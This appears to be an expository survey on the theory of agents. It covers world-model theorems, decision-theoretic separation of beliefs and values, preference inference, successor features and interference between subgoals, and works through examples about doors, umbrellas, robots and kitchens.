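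The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goals specify a set of states and actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these simple goals, and its *depth* $n$ is the length of the list. A composite goal consists of several sequential goals, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

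The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every composite goal of depth at most $n$, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. An agent with $\delta=0.2$ thus succeeds at least 80% as often as a perfect one would. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can compute an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

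$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error shrinks as the goals get longer, even if $\delta$ is close to 1.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot is in a building with a sticky door, and each push opens the door with probability $p=0.3$. The questioner gives the robot a composite goal with two branches. In the first branch, the robot must turn left and then push the door ten times, and the door must open at most $k$ times. In the second, it must turn right and then push the door ten times, and the door must open more than $k$ times. The turn only shows which branch the robot has chosen.

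The robot can always get back to the door, and there is no deadline, so its chance of success depends only on how often ten pushes are enough to open the door.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left |

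An optimal robot switches from right to left at $k=3$, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since any $p$ between about 0.259 and 0.355 produces the same switch. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at $k=30$, which narrows $p$ to between 0.296 and 0.306.

A robot with $\delta=0.2$ may choose the worse branch only if that branch is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. With ten pushes, the worse branch falls below that threshold in every row of the table, so this robot must also switch at 3. With 100 pushes, it may switch anywhere from 29 to 31. The questioner needs to see only the robot's first move, so never watches it push anything.

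Each attempt adds two subgoals (push the door, get the required result), so $N$ attempts make a goal of depth $2N+1$. For $p=0.3$ and $\delta=0$, the theorem's limit on the error is 0.145 for 10 attempts and 0.046 for 100. The probabilities of rare events are harder to determine. An optimal agent facing goals with 100 attempts makes the same choices for every probability below about 0.7%, so it can act optimally on all of these goals without distinguishing an accident that has a 0.1% chance from one that is impossible.

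### Why short-sighted agents escape

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals must all be achieved by the very next state. To reach $s'$ in one step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead there, not how likely. If all the actions have the same chance of success, every choice is optimal, and an observer learns nothing about that chance from the agent's choice. Longer goals avoid this problem because the agent must choose between outcomes that depend on the same probability but involve a different number of repetitions or the opposite result.

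The theorem therefore applies only to agents that succeed at long sequences, and only to the parts of the world that those sequences test. A real animal or machine may manage with well-tuned immediate responses, in which case its success and choices need not carry much information about transition probabilities.

The earlier paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related result that varies the environment instead of the goal. An agent that keeps its regret low under a large set of changes to the environment must have learned an approximate causal model. This requires more knowledge than predicting what happens in an unchanged environment. For example, if a room's temperature and thermometer reading change together, an agent can plan in the room as it is by knowing only the probabilities of the next pair of values. To cope with a broken thermometer,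 it must also know that the temperature drives the reading and not the reverse, and in general those probabilities don't determine the direction.

### Testing the theorem and weakening its assumptions

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and 0.155 with goals of depth 600. With 10,000 steps, the errors were 0.066 and 0.031. The recovered models were fairly accurate even though every agent failed completely at some goals, and so none met the theorem's condition for any $\delta$ below 1. However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience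 and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has, but not whether an agent trained without one would acquire it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The proof then requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two branches always does at least half as well as the best agent and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two branches suffice, similar to those Richens and colleagues used in their experiments. For the sticky door, an optimal agent would rather aim for three failures in a row (probability 0.343) than for one success (0.3), and for one success than for four failures in a row (0.240). These two preferences put $p$ between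 0.276 and 0.318. With such goals the error shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$, faster than the original bound.

Cifuentes's extension of the theorem to partial observability covers even an agent whose observations are all identical, so long as it succeeds at the goals. He explains that the goals are about the true states and have no deadline. An agent can therefore make its first choice, the only step that takes skill, then move at random and complete the sequence without ever finding out that it did. The result would fail if the goals were about observations instead, because a blind agent could then be optimal while knowing nothing about the states. He suspects that penalizing delay might also undo the result.

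*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee on every goal with a guarantee on the average across goals. It reduces prediction to bets between two opposite results. If one side of a bet has an 80% chance of winning and the agent picks the other side with probability $w$, the agent loses a fraction $0.75w$ of the best achievable success rate. An agent whose average loss on such bets is at most 3% therefore picks the wrong side at most 4% of the time. On a bet with odds of 51 to 49, an agent that always picks the wrong side still loses less than 4%, so keeping losses low on close bets requires very little knowledge.

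The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose two histories are equally common, and the 80% side of the bet is "yes" after one and "no" after the other. An agent that stores both histories the same way must bet the same way after both, so its average loss is 37.5%. An agent with a low loss must therefore store them differently. Classical theory had shown that a belief state is sufficient for optimal action, and Nayebi shows that something like a belief state is also necessary, to the extent that the tasks test it.

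The most direct criticism of the 2025 theorem is of its premise. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that real agents are never equally good everywhere. It proves that, for any non-optimal agent of a certain kind and any $\delta$ below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails to meet the theorem's guarantee. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as the best at each of 500 independent stages does less than 1% as well overall. The theorem's limit of ever longer goals would then apply to no imperfect agent. But the proof covers only agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, without remembering what they have already done. Such agents are poorly suited to following a long list of subgoals, and an agent with memory might do better.

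Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. If an agent does well on these goals, its implied estimate of that transition's probability is accurate, even if it is wrong elsewhere. For $p=0.3$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=100$, their bound on the error is about 0.017. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can be used only to check an agent's knowledge of a world the examiner already understands, not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

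### A table with no predictor in it

All these results start from an agent's behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. The 2025 theorem establishes that an observer can compute the world's dynamics from the agent's behaviour. It doesn't establish that the agent has a distinct part that predicts, which its other parts consult, and Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how, or whether, the agent uses the model.

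An agent can satisfy every condition of the theorem without predicting anything. Suppose it uses a huge lookup table that lists the correct action for each combination of goal and possible history. The questioning procedure recovers accurate probabilities from the table, but the agent only finds the relevant entry and takes the action listed there. The probabilities are spread across the entries for many different goals.

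The agent structure problem is whether behaviour of this sort nevertheless points to a certain kind of internal organisation. Scott Garrabrant posed it in 2019 by asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and Wentworth took it up in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) reports that his project was too short to find and prove a theorem. *Behavior versus structure* explains that the answer matters in practice because good behaviour on some inputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others, whereas the right structure would.

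The obvious objection to the lookup table is that it would be too large to store. In the experiments by Richens and colleagues, each action in each state had at most five possible results. With 20 starting states and 5 actions, there can be nearly two million billion ten-step histories, and the table needs an entry for each history under every goal. A table of transition probabilities for the same world has 2,000 entries. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) makes the general argument that even with the most efficient encoding, a lookup table keeps growing with the number of its entries, and eventually needs a longer program than one that computes the answers. Something would also have to produce a correct table of this size, and perhaps only a process that predicts could do so.

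Limited memory is thus a reason to expect compression, as in Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, but a weaker reason to expect a separate predictor. A compact agent could also consist of many overlapping rules of thumb, each combining a little knowledge of the dynamics with preferences about what to do. No theorem yet rules this out for agents of realistic size, so researchers have examined the internals of trained agents.

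### Inside networks that play Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and success depends on looking ahead. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to play the game using only reward, with no component designed to predict the next position. The trained network solved more levels when it ran for a few extra steps before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

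Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network of this type in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025). It has three layers and runs through them three times for each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. The researchers trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that read only a square's 32 numbers from one layer, to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto that square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never", so a probe has just 160 weights apart from constants, too few to work out a plan by itself. Probes that read the network's activations did much better than probes that read the raw board. When the researchers held the player still for five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate over the fifteen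 passes.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues intervened. They designed levels with a short and a long route. To write in a plan for the long route, they altered the activations along the routes using the directions the probes had learned. This made the player take the long route far more often than adding random vectors did. The representation therefore causes the moves as well as correlating with them.

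Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a 1.29-million-parameter network of the same design. Their probes predicted the player's future actions, and changing the hidden state along the probes' directions changed what the player did. The player sometimes paces in circles at the start of a hard level, apparently to gain time for computing, and it does this less when given extra steps to think. After they modified the network, it solved levels larger than the 10 by 10 boards it was built for. In a later study (2025), they traced part of how the network plans. Certain channels represent moves in certain directions, and learned filters extend a path from square to square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Those filters serve as a transition model. But the network treats each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan.

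These networks look ahead even though nobody gave them a model, which is evidence against their being just bundles of reflexes. There is weaker evidence that they have a separate part for prediction. The probes decode what will happen given what the player is going to do, whereas a world model in the sense of the 2025 theorem also predicts the results of actions the player won't take. In the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the same activations represent both the path and how good it is, so prediction and evaluation are not separate. The players were also trained on only one kind of goal. By the theorems' reasoning, a player that had to pursue many goals on the same boards would be under more pressure to keep its knowledge of how boxes move in a reusable form.

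### AIXI, which predicts without perceiving

The earlier boat problem had a step before prediction: the filter first estimated the present state from noisy readings. An ideal agent can do without that step. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of such an agent, and it has no list of possible states. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs $q$ that take a sequence of actions and print a sequence of observations and rewards. The weight it gives to an observed sequence $e$, given the actions $a$ so far, is

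$$\xi(e\mid a)=\sum_{q:\,q(a)=e}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. Shorter programs count for more. If only two programs fit everything observed so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12, their weights are in the ratio of four to one, and AIXI expects the first program's next observation with a probability of 80%. It then considers every possible course of future actions and observations up to its horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

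AIXI predicts raw observations from the entire record of past ones, without first turning that record into a description of the present situation. One of its hypotheses, a program $q$, may simulate a room with a camera in it, but AIXI's definition does not require this. Nobody can run AIXI, because no general method can determine which programs will ever print the required sequence. Hutter's restricted version uses only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps, and it still needs time of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ for every action.

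This suggests that separating perception from prediction is a response to limited computation. An agent that has listened 20 times in the tiger problem has one of 1,048,576 possible histories, but only 21 possible leads of one side over the other, and the lead is all it needs. With unlimited resources, it could work from the full history each time and choose just as well. Limited resources explain why an agent would summarise its past, but they don't explain why the summary should describe states of the world. The summary could instead consist of predictions about future observations, which is the form of memory Nayebi's proof uses. Such an agent would have no separate stage for working out where things are before it predicts.

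## Choosing under uncertainty: separating beliefs from values

An agent that can predict what will happen still has to judge which outcomes it wants. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has a belief about how likely rain is and cares to some degree about staying dry and keeping their hands free. Expected utility theory represents beliefs as probabilities of possible states of the world and values as utilities of outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage argued that an observer could infer both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's choices alone.

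### How Savage gets two functions from one set of choices

In Savage's theory an *act* assigns an outcome to every state. Going out without an umbrella, for example, leads to a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a soaking if it rains. The agent has a preference between any two acts, including acts that nobody could perform. If these preferences satisfy six axioms, there is exactly one probability function $P$, and one utility function $u$ apart from the choice of its zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act $f$ with the higher

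$$U(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Two of the axioms are mainly responsible for separating beliefs from values. The *sure-thing principle* is that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that outcome is. This lets the agent value an act state by state and add up the results. The other axiom, *state neutrality*, is that an agent that prefers one outcome to another prefers it whichever state occurs. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced the principle as an informal idea that motivated both axioms.

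A third axiom says that if the agent would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads, it must make the same choice for any other prize. Savage can then define "more likely" as "preferred for betting on". Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, its probability of rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Once the agent's probabilities are known, we can measure its utilities from its choices between gambles. We can set the utility of a soaking to 0 and that of a dry walk without an umbrella to 1. If the agent is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a gamble with a 75% chance of the dry walk and a 25% chance of the soaking, then carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.75.

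Many people violate the sure-thing principle. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with gambles like those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). One of 100 tickets will be drawn. The safe option pays \$2,400 on every ticket, and the risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, \$2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and \$2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the safe option. But if both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people switch to the risky one. In each version, those tickets pay the same under both options, so by the sure-thing principle they shouldn't affect the choice. For these people, the value of winning nothing seems to depend on what they could have had for certain, and the state-by-state division fails.

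State neutrality has a different problem. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be described as "lemonade in hot weather" for its value to stay constant. But Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. The more detail the outcomes contain, the more of these contradictory acts the agent has to rank.

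### Two beliefs behind the same choices

An agent may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still have different beliefs from the ones he derives. Suppose it gives dry weather and rain a probability of 0.5 each. If we change these to 0.8 and 0.2, and multiply the utility of every outcome by 0.625 when it is dry and by 2.5 when it rains, the expected utility of each option stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices.

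| | Utility if dry | Utility if rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5** | | | |
| No umbrella | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Probabilities 0.8 and 0.2** | | | |
| No umbrella | 6.25 | 5 | 6 |
| Umbrella | 4.375 | 17.5 | 7 |

Because $0.8\times0.625$ and $0.2\times2.5$ are both 0.5, every act keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same. An agent that thinks rain has a 50% chance behaves like one that thinks it has a 20% chance but cares four times as much about what happens if it rains. Choices depend on the products $P(s)\,u_s(x)$, where $u_s(x)$ is the utility of outcome $x$ in state $s$. Different probabilities and utilities can give the same products, so choices alone don't determine either one.

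The axioms don't exclude the second description. Multiplying utilities by a positive number doesn't change the order of outcomes in each state, so state neutrality holds. Bets on dry weather and on rain also remain equally attractive for every prize. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that such a description exists for any alternative probabilities, as long as no state has probability zero. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the apparent uniqueness of Savage's probability to an unstated assumption that an act with the same outcome in every state has the same utility in every state.

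Watching the agent learn doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart either. Suppose the agent hears a forecast of rain from a forecaster who is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. The agent's probability of rain rises to 0.8 under the first description and 0.5 under the second, but Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of products by the same factors, so the two descriptions still imply the same choices.

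Even when the prizes are money, a person's bets don't determine which currency has constant utility, and the choice of currency changes the probabilities an observer infers. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example about exchange rates. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100 yen in one state and 400 yen in the other, and a person who values small sums in proportion to their size is indifferent between winning a dollar in either state. An observer who assumes that dollars have constant utility infers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The same person is indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state and 400 yen in the second, so an observer who assumes that yen have constant utility infers 0.8 and 0.2.

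### Evidence that could separate them

One reply is to use the agent's hypothetical preferences as well as its actual choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution, and requires them to be consistent with its actual preferences. If the agent is told to assume a 50% chance of rain, then on the first description it is still indifferent between winning a prize in dry weather and winning it in rain, but on the second it prefers to win in rain, because the prize is worth four times as much to it then.

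*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that this method doesn't guarantee a unique belief, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probability. It finds that a system originally due to Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. In the version described in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the agent also ranks lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as a 30% chance of rain with an umbrella and a 70% chance of dry weather without one. These rankings must agree with its ordinary preferences within each state. Nobody can actually offer such a lottery on tomorrow's weather, so the observer has to rely on what the agent reports about imaginary choices.

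Actual choices can be enough if the agent influences which state occurs. With an umbrella, the agent on the first description gets 7 points in any weather and has no reason to change it. On the second description it gets 17.5 points in rain and 4.375 otherwise, so it would pay to have clouds seeded. More generally, any alternative description multiplies the two probabilities by some positive numbers $a$ and $b$ and divides the utilities by them. The new probabilities must still add up to 1:

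$$0.5a+0.5b=1.$$

This has many solutions, including $a=1.6$ and $b=0.4$, which give the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 above. But if the agent can also choose acts under which dry weather has probability 0.7, then $0.7a+0.3b=1$ must also hold, and the only solution is $a=b=1$. Baccelli proves a general version, which requires as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. He assumes that no way of using influence is more burdensome to the agent than another, and that utility may depend on the state but not on the act.

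The same algebra covers some agents that have no influence but don't maximise expected utility. An agent might think the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, and judge each act by whichever figure makes it look worst. It then uses 60% for a picnic and 30% for a bet on rain, so its choices again involve more than one set of probabilities. The observer can identify a unique range, but Baccelli cautions that it may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs.

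### Jeffrey's theory, where acts are propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory (1965) avoids Savage's impossible acts. Everything the agent values or believes is a proposition, including "I carry an umbrella". The desirability of a proposition $X$ is an average over the ways $X_i$ in which it could be true:

$$\mathrm{Des}(X)=\sum_i \mathrm{Des}(X_i)\,P(X_i\mid X).$$

The probabilities of the states may depend on the act, and they should when a smoker is deciding whether to quit and the states are lengths of life. Savage's theory requires the modeller to find states that are independent of the act, so the modeller must already know something about what the agent believes.

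Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s, but it leaves beliefs less determinate than Savage's theorem appears to. Set the desirability of the whole situation to zero, choose a number $c$, and define

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,(1+c\,\mathrm{Des}(X)),\qquad \mathrm{Des}'(X)=\frac{\mathrm{Des}(X)}{1+c\,\mathrm{Des}(X)}.$$

The product of probability and desirability is unchanged, so the averaging rule still holds. The order of desirabilities is also unchanged if $1+c\,\mathrm{Des}(X)$ is always positive. Suppose dry weather and rain have probability 0.5 each and desirabilities $+1$ and $-1$. With $c=0.6$, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the desirabilities become 0.625 and $-2.5$. The multipliers are the same as in the umbrella example, but here they depend on how good a proposition is, so the new agent is more optimistic and minds bad news more. If desirability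 has no limit in either direction, every $c$ other than zero makes some probability negative, so the probabilities can no longer be changed in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to restore uniqueness when desirabilities are bounded. James Joyce adds conditions on the agent's judgements of which propositions are more likely, and Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditional statements. Joyce also thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave beliefs open, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to determine them. This seems the better reading of the umbrella example too, since beliefs are real enough to matter there, but an observer needs some evidence about them besides preferences.

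### When the agent may be making mistakes

Savage and Jeffrey assume that the agent combines its beliefs and values correctly. People often don't, so an observer must also infer how they combine them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy $\pi$, and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

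Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the agent's policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. For example, suppose a woman takes her umbrella when it rains, except when she is late. The natural explanation is that she wants to stay dry and forgets things when she hurries, but at least four other explanations also fit everything she does.

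| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Her natural planner, but aiming at the opposite of its reward | Getting wet |

Observers normally reject strange hypotheses because they are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Suppose the simplest pair that fits takes 10,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, and another short program, say 100 bits, turns the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table, so each of them takes at most 10,100 bits. The fourth pair only reverses two signs, so it is about as complex as the natural account,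 but a helper who accepted it would try to get her wet.

The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these conversions are short. Someone could design a language that describes the natural pair in one symbol, but only if they already knew which pair that was. A more serious limitation is that a pair can be within 100 bits of the simplest one and still be unlikely. Under AIXI's rule for weighting programs by length, ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less likely. To conclude that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, one also has to show that the natural pair is considerably longer.

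Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. An account of someone's biases has to include their sizes, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions. These choices add information that the policy doesn't contain. The argument is strongest if the natural pair is whatever people would judge reasonable. If it is instead the process in the woman's brain that produces her behaviour, the shortest description of her policy might include that process, which would make the natural pair about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, it would be no simpler than its own negative, because a program that minimises isn't longer than one that maximises.

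Watching the woman in more environments helps only if the observer already assumes something about her planner. If she were known to be perfectly rational, watching her in enough different environments would reveal her reward function, except for its zero point and scale. Without that assumption, the reversed planner with the reversed reward matches her behaviour in every environment, because the two reversals cancel. The 2025 theorem about world models avoids this problem because the questioner sets the agent's goals.

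Modest assumptions can rule out several candidates. If her reward depends only on whether she gets wet, it can't simply reward whatever she does. If it must also influence her behaviour, it can't be the zero reward, and if she gets what she wants more often than chance would give her, the reversed pair is ruled out too. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they specify what counts as approximately rational and don't come from observation. People routinely agree about what others want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

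Assumptions can also be wrong. A common one is that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. If the woman forgets her umbrella on 90% of the rainy mornings when she is late, someone using this model would mistake her systematic lapse for a preference, and conclude that she values leaving the umbrella $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units, more than taking it. Some researchers model particular biases, such as excessive discounting of the future, and infer the preferences at the same time. This works to the extent that they have chosen the right biases.

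### Building the division in

A designer doesn't have to infer the division and can simply build it. Suppose the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot w$. The features $\phi$ describe what happens, and the weights $w$ express how much the agent wants it. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$ after taking $a$, the value of $a$ with discount factor $\gamma$ is

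$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\phi_t\cdot w=\Big(\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi_t\Big)\cdot w=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The weights come out of the sum because they are the same at every step. What remains, $\psi^\pi$, is a prediction of the features that the agent will encounter, its *successor features*. Peter Dayan introduced a version in 1993, and Barreto and colleagues generalised it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for agents whose rewards change while their environment stays the same. An agent can learn $\psi^\pi$ without any rewards, since it obeys the same kind of recursion as value does:

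$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\psi^\pi(s',a').$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) divides value learning into two problems, predicting features under the current policy and estimating the reward in each state.

Imagine a fruit-picking robot at a junction. The path on the left leads to a room with two doors, one with 4 apples behind it and one with 5 pears. The path on the right leads to a table with 1 apple and 2 pears. The robot can make only one of these pickings, it receives the fruit one step after the junction, and $\gamma=0.9$. It has learned to collect apples, so its policy is to go left and open the apple door. Counting apples first and pears second, its successor features at the junction are

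$$\psi(\text{left})=0.9\,(4,0)=(3.6,\,0),\qquad \psi(\text{right})=0.9\,(1,2)=(0.9,\,1.8).$$

With weights $(1,0)$, left is worth 3.6 and right is worth 0.9, so the robot goes left. If its owner now wants pears, the weights become $(0,1)$, making left worth 0 and right worth 1.8. The robot then goes right on its next trip without learning anything new about the building.

But turning right is a mistake, because going left and opening the pear door would be worth $0.9\times5=4.5$. The stored prediction for "left" contains no pears because it assumes that the robot will open the apple door, as its old policy did. The robot would choose the correct door if it were already in the room, but it never gets there because it relies on this prediction at the junction. Successor features therefore give the exact value of an old policy under a new goal, but not necessarily the best policy for that goal.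 An agent with a model of the individual transitions can find the best policy, but it has to plan again each time the goal changes.

Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If the robot had also learned to collect pears, it would have stored $(0,\,4.5)$ for "left", and it would go left for either fruit. The robot is still limited to the futures that its stored policies lead to. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) proposes a representation that generalises across policies.

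The features can also be inadequate. If the owner wants ripe fruit and no feature records ripeness, no weights can express the goal. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the recursion for values may hold only approximately, depending on the features. If someone rearranges the rooms, the predictions are out of date whatever the goal. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) addresses this by treating successor features from old environments as noisy measurements of those in the new one.

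A simpler robot could store only the two values for apples, 3.6 and 0.9. As long as its owner wanted apples and the rooms stayed the same, it would behave exactly like the robot with separate features and weights. If the owner asked for pears instead, the robot with separate features and weights would change direction at once, while the simpler robot would keep looking for apples until it had learned new values.

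## Cooking a meal: subgoals that interfere with one another

An agent that predicts well and knows what it wants still has to work out how to get it, usually through *subgoals*, intermediate conditions that it aims at because they help with something further. Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), imagine a baker who cares only about making one chocolate cake. The baker has eggs, milk and flour but no cocoa, so fetching cocoa becomes a subgoal. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but there will be no cake if it melts while the baker is out buying cocoa. Fetching cocoa therefore comes with unstated conditions, such as not breaking the eggs in the rush to the shop.

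The example then moves to a restaurant, where the final goal is the restaurant's long-term success and the cake is only one customer's order. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so has to avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any likely dish might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so a chef who uses some eggs has to put the rest back where the others expect them, or someone will waste time searching. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish. A chef who wanted only the cake might hoard them, but one who bakes it to help the restaurant succeed has a reason to leave them free, and even to wipe down a counter for someone else.

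### The form of a subproblem

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subgoals are a different kind of thing from final goals. They picture each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints that protect the other subgoals. If $x$ is the baker's plan for getting cocoa, the problem might be

$$\min_x\ \text{time}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{eggs}(x)\ge 3,\quad \text{oven}(x)=\text{working}.$$

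A final goal can also have constraints, so mathematical form alone doesn't distinguish it from a subgoal. The difference is that a subgoal's constraints come from the rest of the plan. The baker protects three eggs because a later step needs three, and stops protecting them once the batter is mixed.

Nobody yet has a general account of which constraints belong to a subproblem. Wentworth and Lorell propose choosing a class of optimisation problems and a way of splitting them, working through examples, and writing out the implicit constraints. They would then repeat this for other classes and look for a common pattern, ideally with an argument that it is the only right one.

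A commenter suggested that the pattern might be prices. Suppose two chefs share 10 eggs. The cake chef gets $20x-x^2$ points of value from $x$ eggs, and the omelette chef gets $12y-y^2$ from $y$. Without a price, the cake chef takes all ten, and the kitchen earns 100 points. If each egg has an internal price of 6 points, the cake chef takes 7 and the omelette chef takes 3, which yields 118 points, the most that ten eggs can produce. Neither chef needs to know what the other is cooking. This works because each extra egg is worth less than the one before. If instead each chef is making a cake that needs 6 eggs and is worth 12 points, both want eggs at any price below 2 points and neither does at any price above it, so no price ensures that exactly one of them bakes.

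Wentworth and Lorell also conclude that if roughly the same constraints protect most subgoals of most agents, a designer could drop the final goal and build an AI system that works only within those constraints. They expect such a system to avoid interfering with other agents and to keep its actions easy to follow. One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they already share a final goal, and predicted that the proposed system would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with other agents' subgoals, and would keep the batteries available to those agents. The same commenter pointed out that a planner can protect its final goal by checking each action against it, which requires no general constraints but is impossible for an agent without a final goal. The proposal therefore depends on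 agents with conflicting final goals having constraints in common, and the restaurant example provides no evidence that they do.

### What a good order saves

Planning researchers have studied interference between subgoals since the early 1970s. Richard Korf classified the possibilities in 1987, and *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) restates his scheme. Subgoals are *independent* if the agent can complete them in any order, like making toast and laying the table. They are *serialisable* if there is an order in which the agent can always achieve them one after another without undoing an earlier one (*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, 2011), like baking a cake before icing it. If every order requires some undoing, the subgoals are *non-serialisable*. Between these last two cases, some subgoals may form a block that the agent has to achieve together, while the blocks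 themselves can be achieved in order.

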